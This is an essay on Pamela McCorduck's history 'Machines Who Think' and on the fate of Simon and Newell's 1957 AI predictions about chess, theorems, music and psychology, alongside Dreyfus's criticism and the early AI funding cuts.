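# Pamela McCorduck's record of early AI predictions and the field's overoptimism

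## McCorduck's history of AI and how she gathered it

Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what would take intelligence in a person, got its name in the mid-1950s. Within a few years, some of its founders publicly predicted how soon it would succeed. Several of their predicted dates passed without the promised results, and critics have cited those forecasts ever since to argue that AI researchers expect too much too soon. Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021), a Liverpool-born American novelist and journalist, wrote one of the main sources on what the founders thought they were doing, a history of the field called *Machines Who Think*. W. H. Freeman published it in 1979, and it was the first history of AI to find a wide readership.

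For anyone interested in early forecasts, the timing of the book matters most. In her introduction to the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck recalled that nearly all her subjects had been in "robust middle age" when she interviewed them. The dates set by the earliest forecasts had already passed, so she could ask about them. The people who had made those forecasts were still running laboratories and still expected to be proved right, whereas twenty years later they would have been reminiscing.

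Her history centres on four men. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later Carnegie Mellon University), studied how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge, and later won a Nobel prize for this work. Allen Newell met Simon at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the military, and became his doctoral student and then his partner in modelling human thought on computers. John McCarthy named the field, invented the programming language Lisp and founded Stanford's AI laboratory. Marvin Minsky organised the field's first conference with McCarthy, at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and later led the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

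### How the book was made

McCorduck gave two dates for the beginning of her history of AI. Her 2004 foreword opens with McCarthy's emergency landing in a small plane in Alaska in the early summer of 1974. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she dates the landing to 1973 and recalls proposing the book to her husband on 4 July of that year. The memoir draws on a journal she kept at the time, so 1973 is the more likely date for the idea. The interviews took place in 1974 and 1975, according to SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela* (2016), an entry in an online index of archives.

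McCorduck planned to ask the people making the history to tell it, then splice the interviews together, and at first she thought this would be easy. Over lunch, McCarthy tried to talk her out of it because the field's major ideas had not yet emerged, and then talked to her for nearly four hours. His objection is a small piece of evidence that in 1973 one of the founders believed the important discoveries still lay ahead. She taught herself the technical literature, sometimes in tears, and taped interviews with thirty-six people. Most built programs, including Simon, Newell, McCarthy, Minsky and Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play checkers. The list in SNAC also includes Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher and best-known opponent of the field, and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had turned against much of it.

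McCorduck had more trouble finding money than finding people to interview. The National Science Foundation pointed out that she was not a trained historian of science, and the National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down. An anonymous donor at MIT then paid for the travel and transcription. She learned only after publication that the donor was Edward Fredkin, one of her interviewees, who had given the money through his private foundation. The archive entry credits the National Endowment for the Humanities with the grant, but McCorduck's account is more reliable because she wrote the applications.

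She gave the transcripts and research materials to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, a year before the book appeared, according to the university's obituary of her, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021). Other historians can therefore compare what the founders said on tape with what she chose to print, and at least one has done so.

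*Machines Who Think* has fourteen chapters in five parts. McCorduck began with ancient and literary dreams of artificial minds and argued that modern AI was the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition. She then covered the mathematicians and brain theorists of the early twentieth century, the Dartmouth conference, the work of Newell, Simon and their programmer J. C. Shaw, and the chess and checkers programs. Two chapters deal with the field's critics, three with robots, language, vision and the first practical uses, and the last two with whether anyone ought to build such machines and where the work might go. The forecasts come up in the chapter on Dreyfus, which is summarized in the table of contents with the phrase "prophecies, insults, and other scientific high jinks", so she was treating them as part of a quarrel. The same summary describes Dreyfus as a committed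 mind that finds only what it expects to find, and adds that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

For the second edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck (2004) kept the original parts and added a foreword, two timelines and an afterword of about 30,000 words on the quarter-century since the first. The afterword covers the commercial boom of the early 1980s, when, in her words, AI became "a celebrity science". Simon had written to her a few months before his death, urging her to get the book back into print. In her 2019 memoir, she quotes her journals from the years of the interviews, describes how she got McCarthy to cooperate, and gives judgements on the founders that she had not reached, or did not publish, while they were alive.

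### The Logic Theorist

The early confidence came from a program called the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon designed in late 1955 and had working in 1956. It was meant to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic.

The program worked backwards from the formula it had to prove. It first searched the axioms and the theorems already proved for one it could turn into the target by replacing variables with other expressions. If it found one, the proof was complete. If not, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target. Proving A would then be enough, so A became the new target. To prove that A implies C, it could also take a known theorem that A implies B and try to prove that B implies C. It applied the same moves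 to each new problem until it reached something known or ran out of time or memory. It stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs.

The program could not feasibly try every possible sequence of steps, because the number of sequences multiplies with each step. It relied instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. One was to try only known theorems whose structure resembled the target's. As a result, the program could miss a proof that existed.

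The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. Simon wrote to tell Russell, who took it in good humour. As McCorduck tells it, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish an article with a computer program among its authors. Some logicians soon built a faster theorem prover and dismissed the Logic Theorist as primitive. In her view they had missed the point, because Newell and Simon wanted to imitate how people find proofs, not to find them as fast as possible.

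It is easy to see why this encouraged large forecasts. Most people in 1956 thought of computers as machines for arithmetic, but this one was doing work that educated people regarded as close to the highest form of human reasoning. Its makers had gone from a plan to a program in less than a year. The method also seemed applicable beyond logic, since a chess player too faces an excess of possibilities and gets by on rules of thumb. Newell and Simon went straight on to a program they named the General Problem Solver. They came to argue that brains and computers were both physical systems that store and manipulate symbols, and that such a system had everything it needed for general intelligence. On that view, most of the remaining work was more of the same, and a researcher could reasonably guess how long it would take.

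The inference from logic to everything else was weak, because *Principia* offers a few axioms, exact rules and a clear test of success, and few human tasks offer any of these. McCorduck conceded this in 2019, writing that the emphasis on reasoning had misled the field, since reasoning was necessary to intelligent behaviour "but hardly sufficient". Simon showed no such doubts when she interviewed him in 1975. He told her he had been surprised in the 1950s at how few people noticed that they were "living in a different world now", and he thought that anyone still debating whether computers could think had not absorbed the lesson.

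### "We invented a thinking machine"

The best-known story in the book comes from Edward Feigenbaum, who later became a leading figure in AI. In January 1956 he was an undergraduate in one of Simon's courses. Feigenbaum told McCorduck that Simon walked into class and announced that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The students looked blank. Simon put down some manuals for an IBM computer and told them to go home and find out what he meant by a machine.

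This remark, which writers on AI's overoptimism often cite, is a claim about the present rather than a forecast. Anyone in the room could in principle have tested it that day by asking to see the machine. According to McCorduck, Newell, Shaw and Simon had a design but did not yet have a program running on a computer. Simon had tried out the design by getting his wife and children to act the parts of its components. The claim was therefore premature by some months. Whether it was also wrong depends on what counts as thinking, and no later event could settle that.

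A dated forecast is a statement that a specified thing will happen by a specified time, so people can later judge whether it was right. Simon and Newell's four predictions of 1957, each with a ten-year limit, are dated forecasts, as is Simon's 1965 assertion that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. McCarthy's habitual answer, that AI might arrive in four years or in four hundred, is not one in any useful sense, because almost nothing could show it to be mistaken. Only dated forecasts can yield a record of accuracy. Boasts like the one in the classroom are evidence of mood, and in this case the evidence is secondhand. Feigenbaum was recalling a remark some eighteen years old, and Simon laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" when McCorduck repeated it to him.

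### Inside the circle

McCorduck had personal ties to the people she was writing about. As a young woman she had worked on *Computers and Thought*, the first anthology of AI research, which Feigenbaum co-edited, and she later worked for him at Stanford. In 1969 she married the computer scientist Joseph Traub, who soon afterwards took over the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon were the senior figures. She thought the Pittsburgh researchers agreed to her interviews partly to keep her busy, so that she would not press Traub to take a job elsewhere. Newell was wary of her at first. She taught, wrote books and was active in the women's movement, and she believed he thought her a bad influence on his wife. She describes in the memoir's chapter *Allen Newell* how he relaxed once she and Traub had decided to stay and she had shown herself "a serious interviewer".

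McCorduck and Simon were fond of each other. He walked past her house on his way home from work, and almost every week she leaned out of the door and offered him a sherry. In the chapter *Herbert Simon* she quotes her 1974 journal, in which she admits to having "a sweet tooth for Herb". Later, while she was still writing the book, the Simons, the Newells, McCorduck, Traub and another couple formed a discussion group that met about once a month. She dedicated the memoir to her husband's memory and to Feigenbaum. She started out agnostic about AI. By her own account she could not judge its scientific importance, and she gave the most exciting people she had ever met "the benefit of the doubt".

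Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian of science at the University of Notre Dame, reviewed the book in *AI Magazine* in 2003, as the book approached its twenty-fifth anniversary. He granted that no later history had been more successful and that most had borrowed its outline. But he complained that McCorduck tells the story from inside the field, as if AI had grown out of an ancient dream and the exchange of ideas among a few brilliant men. He wrote that she had called her account personal but had not told readers how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon influenced it. He saw Simon's opinions throughout the book, in the central place given to symbol-processing programs, the scorn for philosophers and the choice of the Dartmouth conference as the turning point.

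Mirowski had also read her transcripts. In June 1975 Shaw had told her that he saw AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research", and never as science fiction. Operations research was the mathematical study of military and business decisions, and it had flourished since the Second World War. She did not follow this up. By Mirowski's count, operations research appears only twice in the 1979 book, once in a passing acknowledgement that Simon and Newell first delivered their paper on AI's future successes to the Operations Research Society of America. Mirowski thought the connection between AI and operations research accounted for much that she had left unexplained, including AI's dependence on military money and RAND's role in its early years.

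That omission is serious for anyone reading the forecasts. According to Mirowski, Simon and Newell wanted to extend operations research beyond routine calculation to the ill-defined problems that generals and chief executives face. If so, they were addressing the four predictions to a profession they hoped to win over, and a speaker in that position has reasons, apart from his private estimate, to name a bold date. Readers of a history that begins with Homer's robots are unlikely to consider this. Mirowski had his own thesis to advance, having published a book the year before on the wartime and military roots of modern economics, and he probably attributes too much to operations research. But McCorduck's own material supports him on the narrower point. In her memoir, she quotes Simon telling her that he and Newell had come out of "the behavioral sciences, economics, and operations research".

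But McCorduck's closeness to the researchers also led them to tell her things they probably would not have told a stranger with a tape recorder. In the mid-1970s, Newell dismissed as "bullshit" the comforting idea that people and machines would each go on doing what they did best. He told her that the machines would keep getting smarter and there would not be much left for people to do. Minsky was just as unguarded about his colleagues, telling her in October 1974 that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to be interested in how humans work, while his own group pretended not to care. Mirowski took that line from her transcripts and used it for his own argument.

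Her friendships distorted the book's framing more than its testimony. What the founders said is on tape, and the four predictions have been in print since 1958, so nobody has to rely on her for the wording. The founders' explanations need more care, because a sympathetic listener may accept a weak answer. Simon gave her his reasons for the four predictions in the 1970s, during the same years as the sherry. In *Herbert Simon*, written long after his death, she judged that he had explained himself "not entirely convincingly".

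## The four predictions of Simon and Newell

The predictions that Simon tried to explain to McCorduck come from a talk he wrote with Newell and gave to the Operations Research Society of America in 1957. *Operations Research* published it early in 1958. In the extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon begins by distinguishing well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known and practical method, from ill-structured ones, which include most executive decisions. An ill-structured problem may have terms that are words, as in a policy on sick leave, or it may have vague goals or no known workable method. Simon told his listeners that they had done more for the factory manager than for the vice-president, and that heuristic programs were beginning to make the harder problems approachable.

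He warned them that successful programs of this kind were still very few. His examples were the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that knew "the rudiments of chess". On the strength of these, and of the speed at which research was moving, he made four predictions for the next ten years:

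1. The "world's chess champion" will be a computer, unless the rules keep computers out.
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

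Simon then summed up by saying that the world already contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind could. This last claim was by far the largest in the talk, but it has no date. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a grantmaker's review of the early record, calls its meaning unclear and infers from the four predictions that Simon had the next few decades in mind. That inference is reasonable, but without a stated date nobody can mark the claim right or wrong as they can the four predictions.

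The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced the optimisation method called dynamic programming, objected in the same journal within months. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words meant when applied to machines. Simon and Newell replied that they had given no special explanation because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

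The bold reply made their position harder to defend. The Logic Theorist learned in a thin sense, by reusing its own theorems, but people mean much more than that when they say that a child learns. Joseph Weizenbaum made much the same complaint twenty-five years later in The New York Review of Books, in a review of *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. He wrote that the Japanese had little left to do by the standards Simon and Newell had evidently held in the 1950s, but that their prospects were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

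Bellman was attacking the claim about existing machines, but his point also applies to the predictions, and to some more than others. "Important", "considerable aesthetic value" and "most theories" are far more open to argument than "chess champion", whose meaning is clear.

### Why chess

Simon and Newell promised an audience of management scientists a chess champion because chess has too many possible lines of play for any computer to follow them all to the end. In a typical position a player has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side produces roughly a thousand possible positions, two moves each a million, and three moves each a billion. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, concluded in 1950 that a program should examine only the important lines, such as captures and major threats, and follow those further. He thought such a program would play "a fairly strong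 game" (quoted in Dreyfus, 1992, *What Computers Still Can't Do*).

Choosing which lines of play to examine looks like judgement. If a program could do it well enough to beat the best chess players, the same ability might help with an executive's ill-structured problems, where exhaustive calculation is also impossible. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon reasoned that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Educated people already ranked chess very high among mental accomplishments. McCorduck recalls in *Allen Newell* that the early programs seemed to confirm an assumption as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence".

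Chess was also convenient to study. Its rules are exact, its results are easy to count, and chess federations rate human players on a numerical scale, so researchers could measure how far a program lagged behind human players. According to *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Simon and later McCarthy called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. In a 1981 interview quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, called computer chess the most important scientific study then under way anywhere.

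All this depended on the assumption that a machine would have to play chess somewhat as people do. Nobody in 1957 could be sure of that, and it turned out to be false.

### Chess, forty years late

Dreyfus reports that Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games, and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. The best program at the deadline was MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. It beat Dreyfus, who described himself as a rank amateur, and won a few tournament games. Dreyfus complained that no AI conference had marked the tenth anniversary by comparing the predictions with the results. A few years after the deadline, he judged the computer "at best a class C amateur" at chess.

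Dreyfus was hardly a neutral judge, but the ratings support his assessment and show that the prediction was far from correct at its deadline. In the United States, class C covers ratings from 1400 to 1599, and ChessBase, which publishes chess software, puts the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. The world champion's rating was then close to 2700. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A gap of 1,300 points therefore implies a ratio of well over a thousand to one.

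On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won the last game of a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who had never lost an official match, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had helped run computer chess tournaments for decades, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that for him as a scientist this was "the end of the experiment".

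Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet mailing list, pointed out that the match was not for the official title, but thought the prediction had arguably come true. Crocker (1997) replied that it would take a few more years, because IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat one man and it would probably have lost in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. That objection was reasonable in 1997, but ChessBase now rates the best programs at almost 4000, more than a thousand points above any human player in history. The prediction still missed its original date, despite its clause about the rules. On the most literal reading, it could never have failed, because no computer has ever had the chance to qualify for the title, but Simon plainly meant that a machine would be good enough to win.

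The chess prediction came true after 40 years rather than ten, but the achievement was narrower than Simon and Newell had hoped. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and relied on this search far more than on any humanlike sense of which moves mattered. McCarthy later wrote, in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, that chess programs capture some human abilities but depend on the limited branching of the game, and that the same ideas are inadequate for Go. Even in 1997, success at chess was not a sign that machines could soon handle a board of directors' problems.

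### An important new theorem

Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the theorem prediction soon afterward in a 1958 paper quoted by Dreyfus, adding that fulfilling it would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. They were writing for other researchers and citing their experience with logic and chess programs, so the prediction is hard to dismiss as showmanship for the operations researchers.

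An early claim of success concerned a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, made it in a review of *Computers and Thought*, the anthology on which McCorduck had worked. The program had proved that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Euclid's proof requires extra lines, but the program's did not. It compared a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with the same triangle read in the other order, ACB. The sides match pair by pair, so the two triangles are congruent, and the angle at B must equal the angle at C. Ashby wrote that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had failed to notice this proof.

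They had not failed, since Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus of Alexandria, who lived around AD 300, and he was right to reject the claim. The program deserved some credit for finding an elegant proof without being shown it, but the theorem is elementary, and neither it nor the proof was new. No other result from before 1967 comes closer to fulfilling the prediction.

A more serious candidate came in 1996, when automated reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory proved that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. Sullivan thought this proof was the closest match he could find, but observed that the program had not discovered the theorem, since Robbins had supplied the statement. He distinguished it from results such as the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians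 proved by combining computer calculation with their own reasoning.

The objection about discovery seems too strict. In the 1957 talk, Simon said the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs for mathematical theorems", and those theorems had been in print for decades. If finding a proof counts as discovery, the Robbins result meets that part of the prediction. It fits the word "important" less well, because little else in mathematics depended on the answer, even though able mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for sixty years.

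Nobody can dispute the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), so a sceptic could still ask how much of the credit belongs to the machine. The second prediction has come true, after 39 years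 if the Robbins theorem was important enough and after 69 if it was not.

### Music and psychology

The music prediction is the only one of the four that Simon might have claimed as nearly fulfilled on the day he made it. In the same talk he said that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was composing music, which he believed was in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. The prediction called for "considerable aesthetic value", and its wording gives no way to measure how far that is from "interesting". It also leaves open how many critics must agree, whether they may know that a computer wrote the piece, and how to divide the credit between the machine and the people who chose its rules. A reader could count the prediction as fulfilled after one admiring review, or only once a piece had entered the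 concert repertoire.

Later commentators have said little about this prediction. Sullivan went through the list in 1997 but could not offer a match for it, and hoped another subscriber might know of one. Dreyfus left it out when he compared Simon's predictions with the results. He introduced the other three with the words "among other things", so he did not claim the list was complete, but his readers did not see the prediction whose failure was hardest to establish.

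For psychology, by contrast, the position in 1967 is fairly clear. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who study the psychology of decision-making, looked at the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which ought to have been quick to adopt the new approach because one of its founders, George Miller, favoured it. They found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the 1960s, and the centre had run no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. One reason was that its computer needed so much debugging and maintenance, which took up 56 of the 83 hours it was in use in an average week in 1965–66.

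Simon met resistance even in his own department. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that from about 1961 he and Newell had money from the National Institute of Mental Health for simulation work and tried to interest their younger colleagues in it. Most of them "felt pushed" and stayed as close as they dared to behaviourism, the older school that avoided discussing mental processes. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie Mellon working in the new style probably doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. On that evidence, most theories in psychology had not taken the predicted form by 1967, even at the university where the prediction was made.

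It is much harder to say whether they ever did. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer once personal computers had entered their laboratories, from the late 1970s. But few of them wrote their theories as working programs. The prediction also allows for "qualitative statements" about programs, which could cover almost any theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval or attention as a limited channel. Read this way, the prediction might be true of much of the research on thinking and memory. It would still leave out a great deal of work on personality, social life and mental illness, and nobody has counted the theories on each side. Simon himself insisted that a program which simulates thought is a psychological theory with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. By that standard the prediction has failed, because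 such programs never became the usual form of theory across psychology.

### How Simon and McCorduck accounted for the failure

McCorduck was Simon's friend, but in the chapter *Herbert Simon* of her memoir she was blunter about his predictions than about most things he did. She wrote that critics who accused AI of failed promises might have had some of his claims in mind. She did not find his own explanation entirely convincing, and asked what had driven him to "such farfetched stuff". Her suggestions are all about his character. He was sharply competitive, he believed that a victory counted only if he had come from behind, and he used what she called "weed-whacker rhetoric" in debate.

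Simon did not accept that the predictions had failed. In September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, asked him where the chess prediction had appeared. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) preserves the exchange. Simon gave him the reference, advised him to read the whole article for the reasoning behind the predictions, and called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn".

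He did not say what made the exercise successful. Presumably he meant that he had named the right achievements when most people thought them impossible, and he deserves some credit for that, at least for chess. He can hardly have meant the dates, since according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an unsigned encyclopedia note, he acknowledged being wrong by a factor of four about chess. But he had put "within ten years" into every prediction, and a listener deciding in 1957 whether to retrain his staff would have cared about the date.

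Hans Berliner, a world champion at correspondence chess who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, remembered Simon giving a different defence. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes the appraisal Berliner published in 2001, after Simon's death. Berliner had laughed at the prediction when he first heard it, because he had seen the articles on the program behind it and knew that it played nothing like master chess. Whenever he raised the matter in later years, Simon replied that science needed such predictions because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". Berliner's memory was not perfect, since he put the talk in 1956 and Simon put it in 1957, but people tend to remember what they were told repeatedly better than a date.

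The two defences do not fit together well. If the predictions were meant to spur people on, missing the date matters little, but the date also reveals little about what Simon expected. If they were serious futurology, missing the date counts against them. The 1958 remark about "only moderate extrapolation" suggests that he expected success within the decade, and that the talk of galvanising the field came later. It is also unclear how much the predictions galvanised anyone. Berliner said that Greenblatt's work had encouraged him to try writing a chess program, though he also thought that without people like Simon nobody would have attempted one that played in a human style.

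McCorduck's explanation from character also has a weakness, because researchers with different temperaments made similar mistakes. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, attended an AI conference in Edinburgh and beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Two months later, as Dreyfus notes, Michie wrote in *Science Journal* that machines could already play chess "at championship level".

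This was a more cautious forecast than Simon's. The opponent was a national champion rather than the best player in the world, and McCarthy and Michie had eleven more years of evidence. They also stood to lose money. McCarthy was willing to name a date for chess, though he would say only that AI in general might take four years or four hundred. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day, in a match in Toronto. The computer Deep Thought beat him in 1989, twenty-one years after the party.

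## The shortfalls, the critics and the AI winters

Hubert Dreyfus first used the four predictions against the field two years before their deadline. He taught philosophy at MIT, and Paul Armer of RAND had hired him to assess AI, expecting an impartial critic. Armer found Dreyfus's paper so hostile that he delayed publishing it, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article. The paper came out in December 1965 and soon became a best seller. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

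Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the four predictions in full and compared them with the progress so far. Everywhere he looked he found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had played legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. After his geometry program, Gelernter published a forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since the first mechanical dictionary, and nobody had a system that translated well.

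Dreyfus drew his account of machine translation from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem. In the first year researchers solved many problems and came to feel that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus thought the whole field of AI had made this mistake. Its members believed that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". If so, a program that proves easy theorems is already partial progress toward general intelligence. But if the activities differ in kind, researchers can learn almost nothing from early successes about how much work remains.

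Dreyfus thought they did differ in kind, and named three human abilities that he believed programs lacked. A chess player's dim awareness of the whole board draws attention to the area that matters, whereas a program has to search through moves. People can see what is essential in a problem instead of proceeding by trial and error, as a program does. Listeners use context to understand an ambiguous sentence without going through every possible meaning. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them depended on these abilities. He thought significant progress on those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

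Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus had not explained how he measured progress or how much of it would prove him wrong. Papert wrote that the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of supersonic airliners each worked on a specialised problem, and that an amateur could mistake this maturity for stagnation. He also argued that the failure of one method does not show that every method must fail, and objected that Dreyfus was drawing conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade".

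Papert was right about the limits of digital computers. Faster machines later beat the world chess champion, and the neural networks that now translate languages and recognise faces run on digital hardware. But two months after the deadline for the four predictions, he denied that the field had stagnated, and the results supported Dreyfus on the pace of progress.

### McCorduck's chapter on Dreyfus

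McCorduck called her chapter on the quarrel "L'Affaire Dreyfus". In the contents pages of the 1979 edition of *Machines Who Think*, she calls Dreyfus the field's "bitterest critic", reports that a computer "walloped him at chess", and says that his demands continue to be met, then adds "(Or do they?)". According to the anthropology blog CASTAC, the computer was running Greenblatt's program MacHack, and MIT's AI laboratory had invited Dreyfus to play against it.

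AI researchers enjoyed this defeat for years. Papert wrote that the machine had won "effortlessly" while Dreyfus's paper was in press. He presumably meant a later article in the *Review of Metaphysics*, because the RAND paper had been out for more than a year when the game took place in 1967. Dreyfus had written in the RAND paper that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and MacHack made that claim out of date. But a weak amateur's loss had no bearing on his main argument, that success at chess would not lead to general intelligence.

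McCorduck's more serious charge was that Dreyfus's derision had alienated readers he might have enlightened. In saying so, she conceded that he had something to teach them. She also asked why AI researchers had made so little effort to contradict him if he was so wrong-headed.

McCorduck is less generous in her memoir, where she says that she treated him respectfully in the book but also told the truth, "which often made him look foolish". According to her journal, when she interviewed him in July 1976 he could not answer some of her objections and admitted, "Yes, that's weak". She asked why AI researchers made him so angry, and he suggested that he was attacking an excessive rationality he disliked in himself. Before the 2004 edition, she asked to reuse her quotations from his book. He refused and told her he was seriously considering suing her for defamation. The new edition was published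 without the quotations, so its readers have to rely more on her account of his argument than readers in 1979 did.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Coefficient Giving's review of early AI forecasts, expected little from Dreyfus's 1965 paper. McCorduck's account had given him the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, was badly misinformed and deserved to be ignored, though other histories were kinder. Dreyfus also worked in the tradition of continental European philosophy, which lowered Muehlhauser's expectations further. After reading the paper, Muehlhauser (2016) judged its criticisms of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the few researchers who replied had often misrepresented it. He admitted that he could not read it as someone in 1965 would have, without knowing what happened next. Hindsight probably doesn't fully explain his judgment, though, because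 Claude Shannon made a similar point in 1961, when he suggested that efficient pattern recognition and translation might "require a different type of computer than any we have today".

Muehlhauser also read Dreyfus charitably. When Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, Muehlhauser took him to mean one programmed by the methods of the time. In a note to her memoir, McCorduck mentions a similar suggestion from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. They proposed that a more accurate title for Dreyfus's book would be *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. Read that way, Dreyfus was right, and McCorduck's chapter undersold him. But he claimed more than that, and he did not retreat. In 2007 he said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." Within a few years neural networks had brought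 AI back to prominence.

### The funding cuts and the disputed first winter

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then stopped funding all translation projects.

The British government relied on a 1973 report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer studies of how the brain functions, but he opposed funding for the ambitious work meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. McCorduck wrote in her journal in 1999 that the report had "more or less killed AI funding" in Britain, and called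 it a piece of rhetoric that had badly hurt the country.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, gives a narrower account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He writes that the Science Research Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Michie had announced in 1968 that machines could already play championship-level chess, which made him an easy target for anyone who thought the field promised too much. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse.

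The American cuts had a different cause. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had funded the laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously, without competitive review or specific deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research with no direct military purpose, because many people during the Vietnam War thought the military had too much power over universities. The agency, renamed DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its grants. The law reduced the freedom of AI researchers and also of others who had missed no deadlines, so it is poor evidence that funders were punishing AI for its forecasts.

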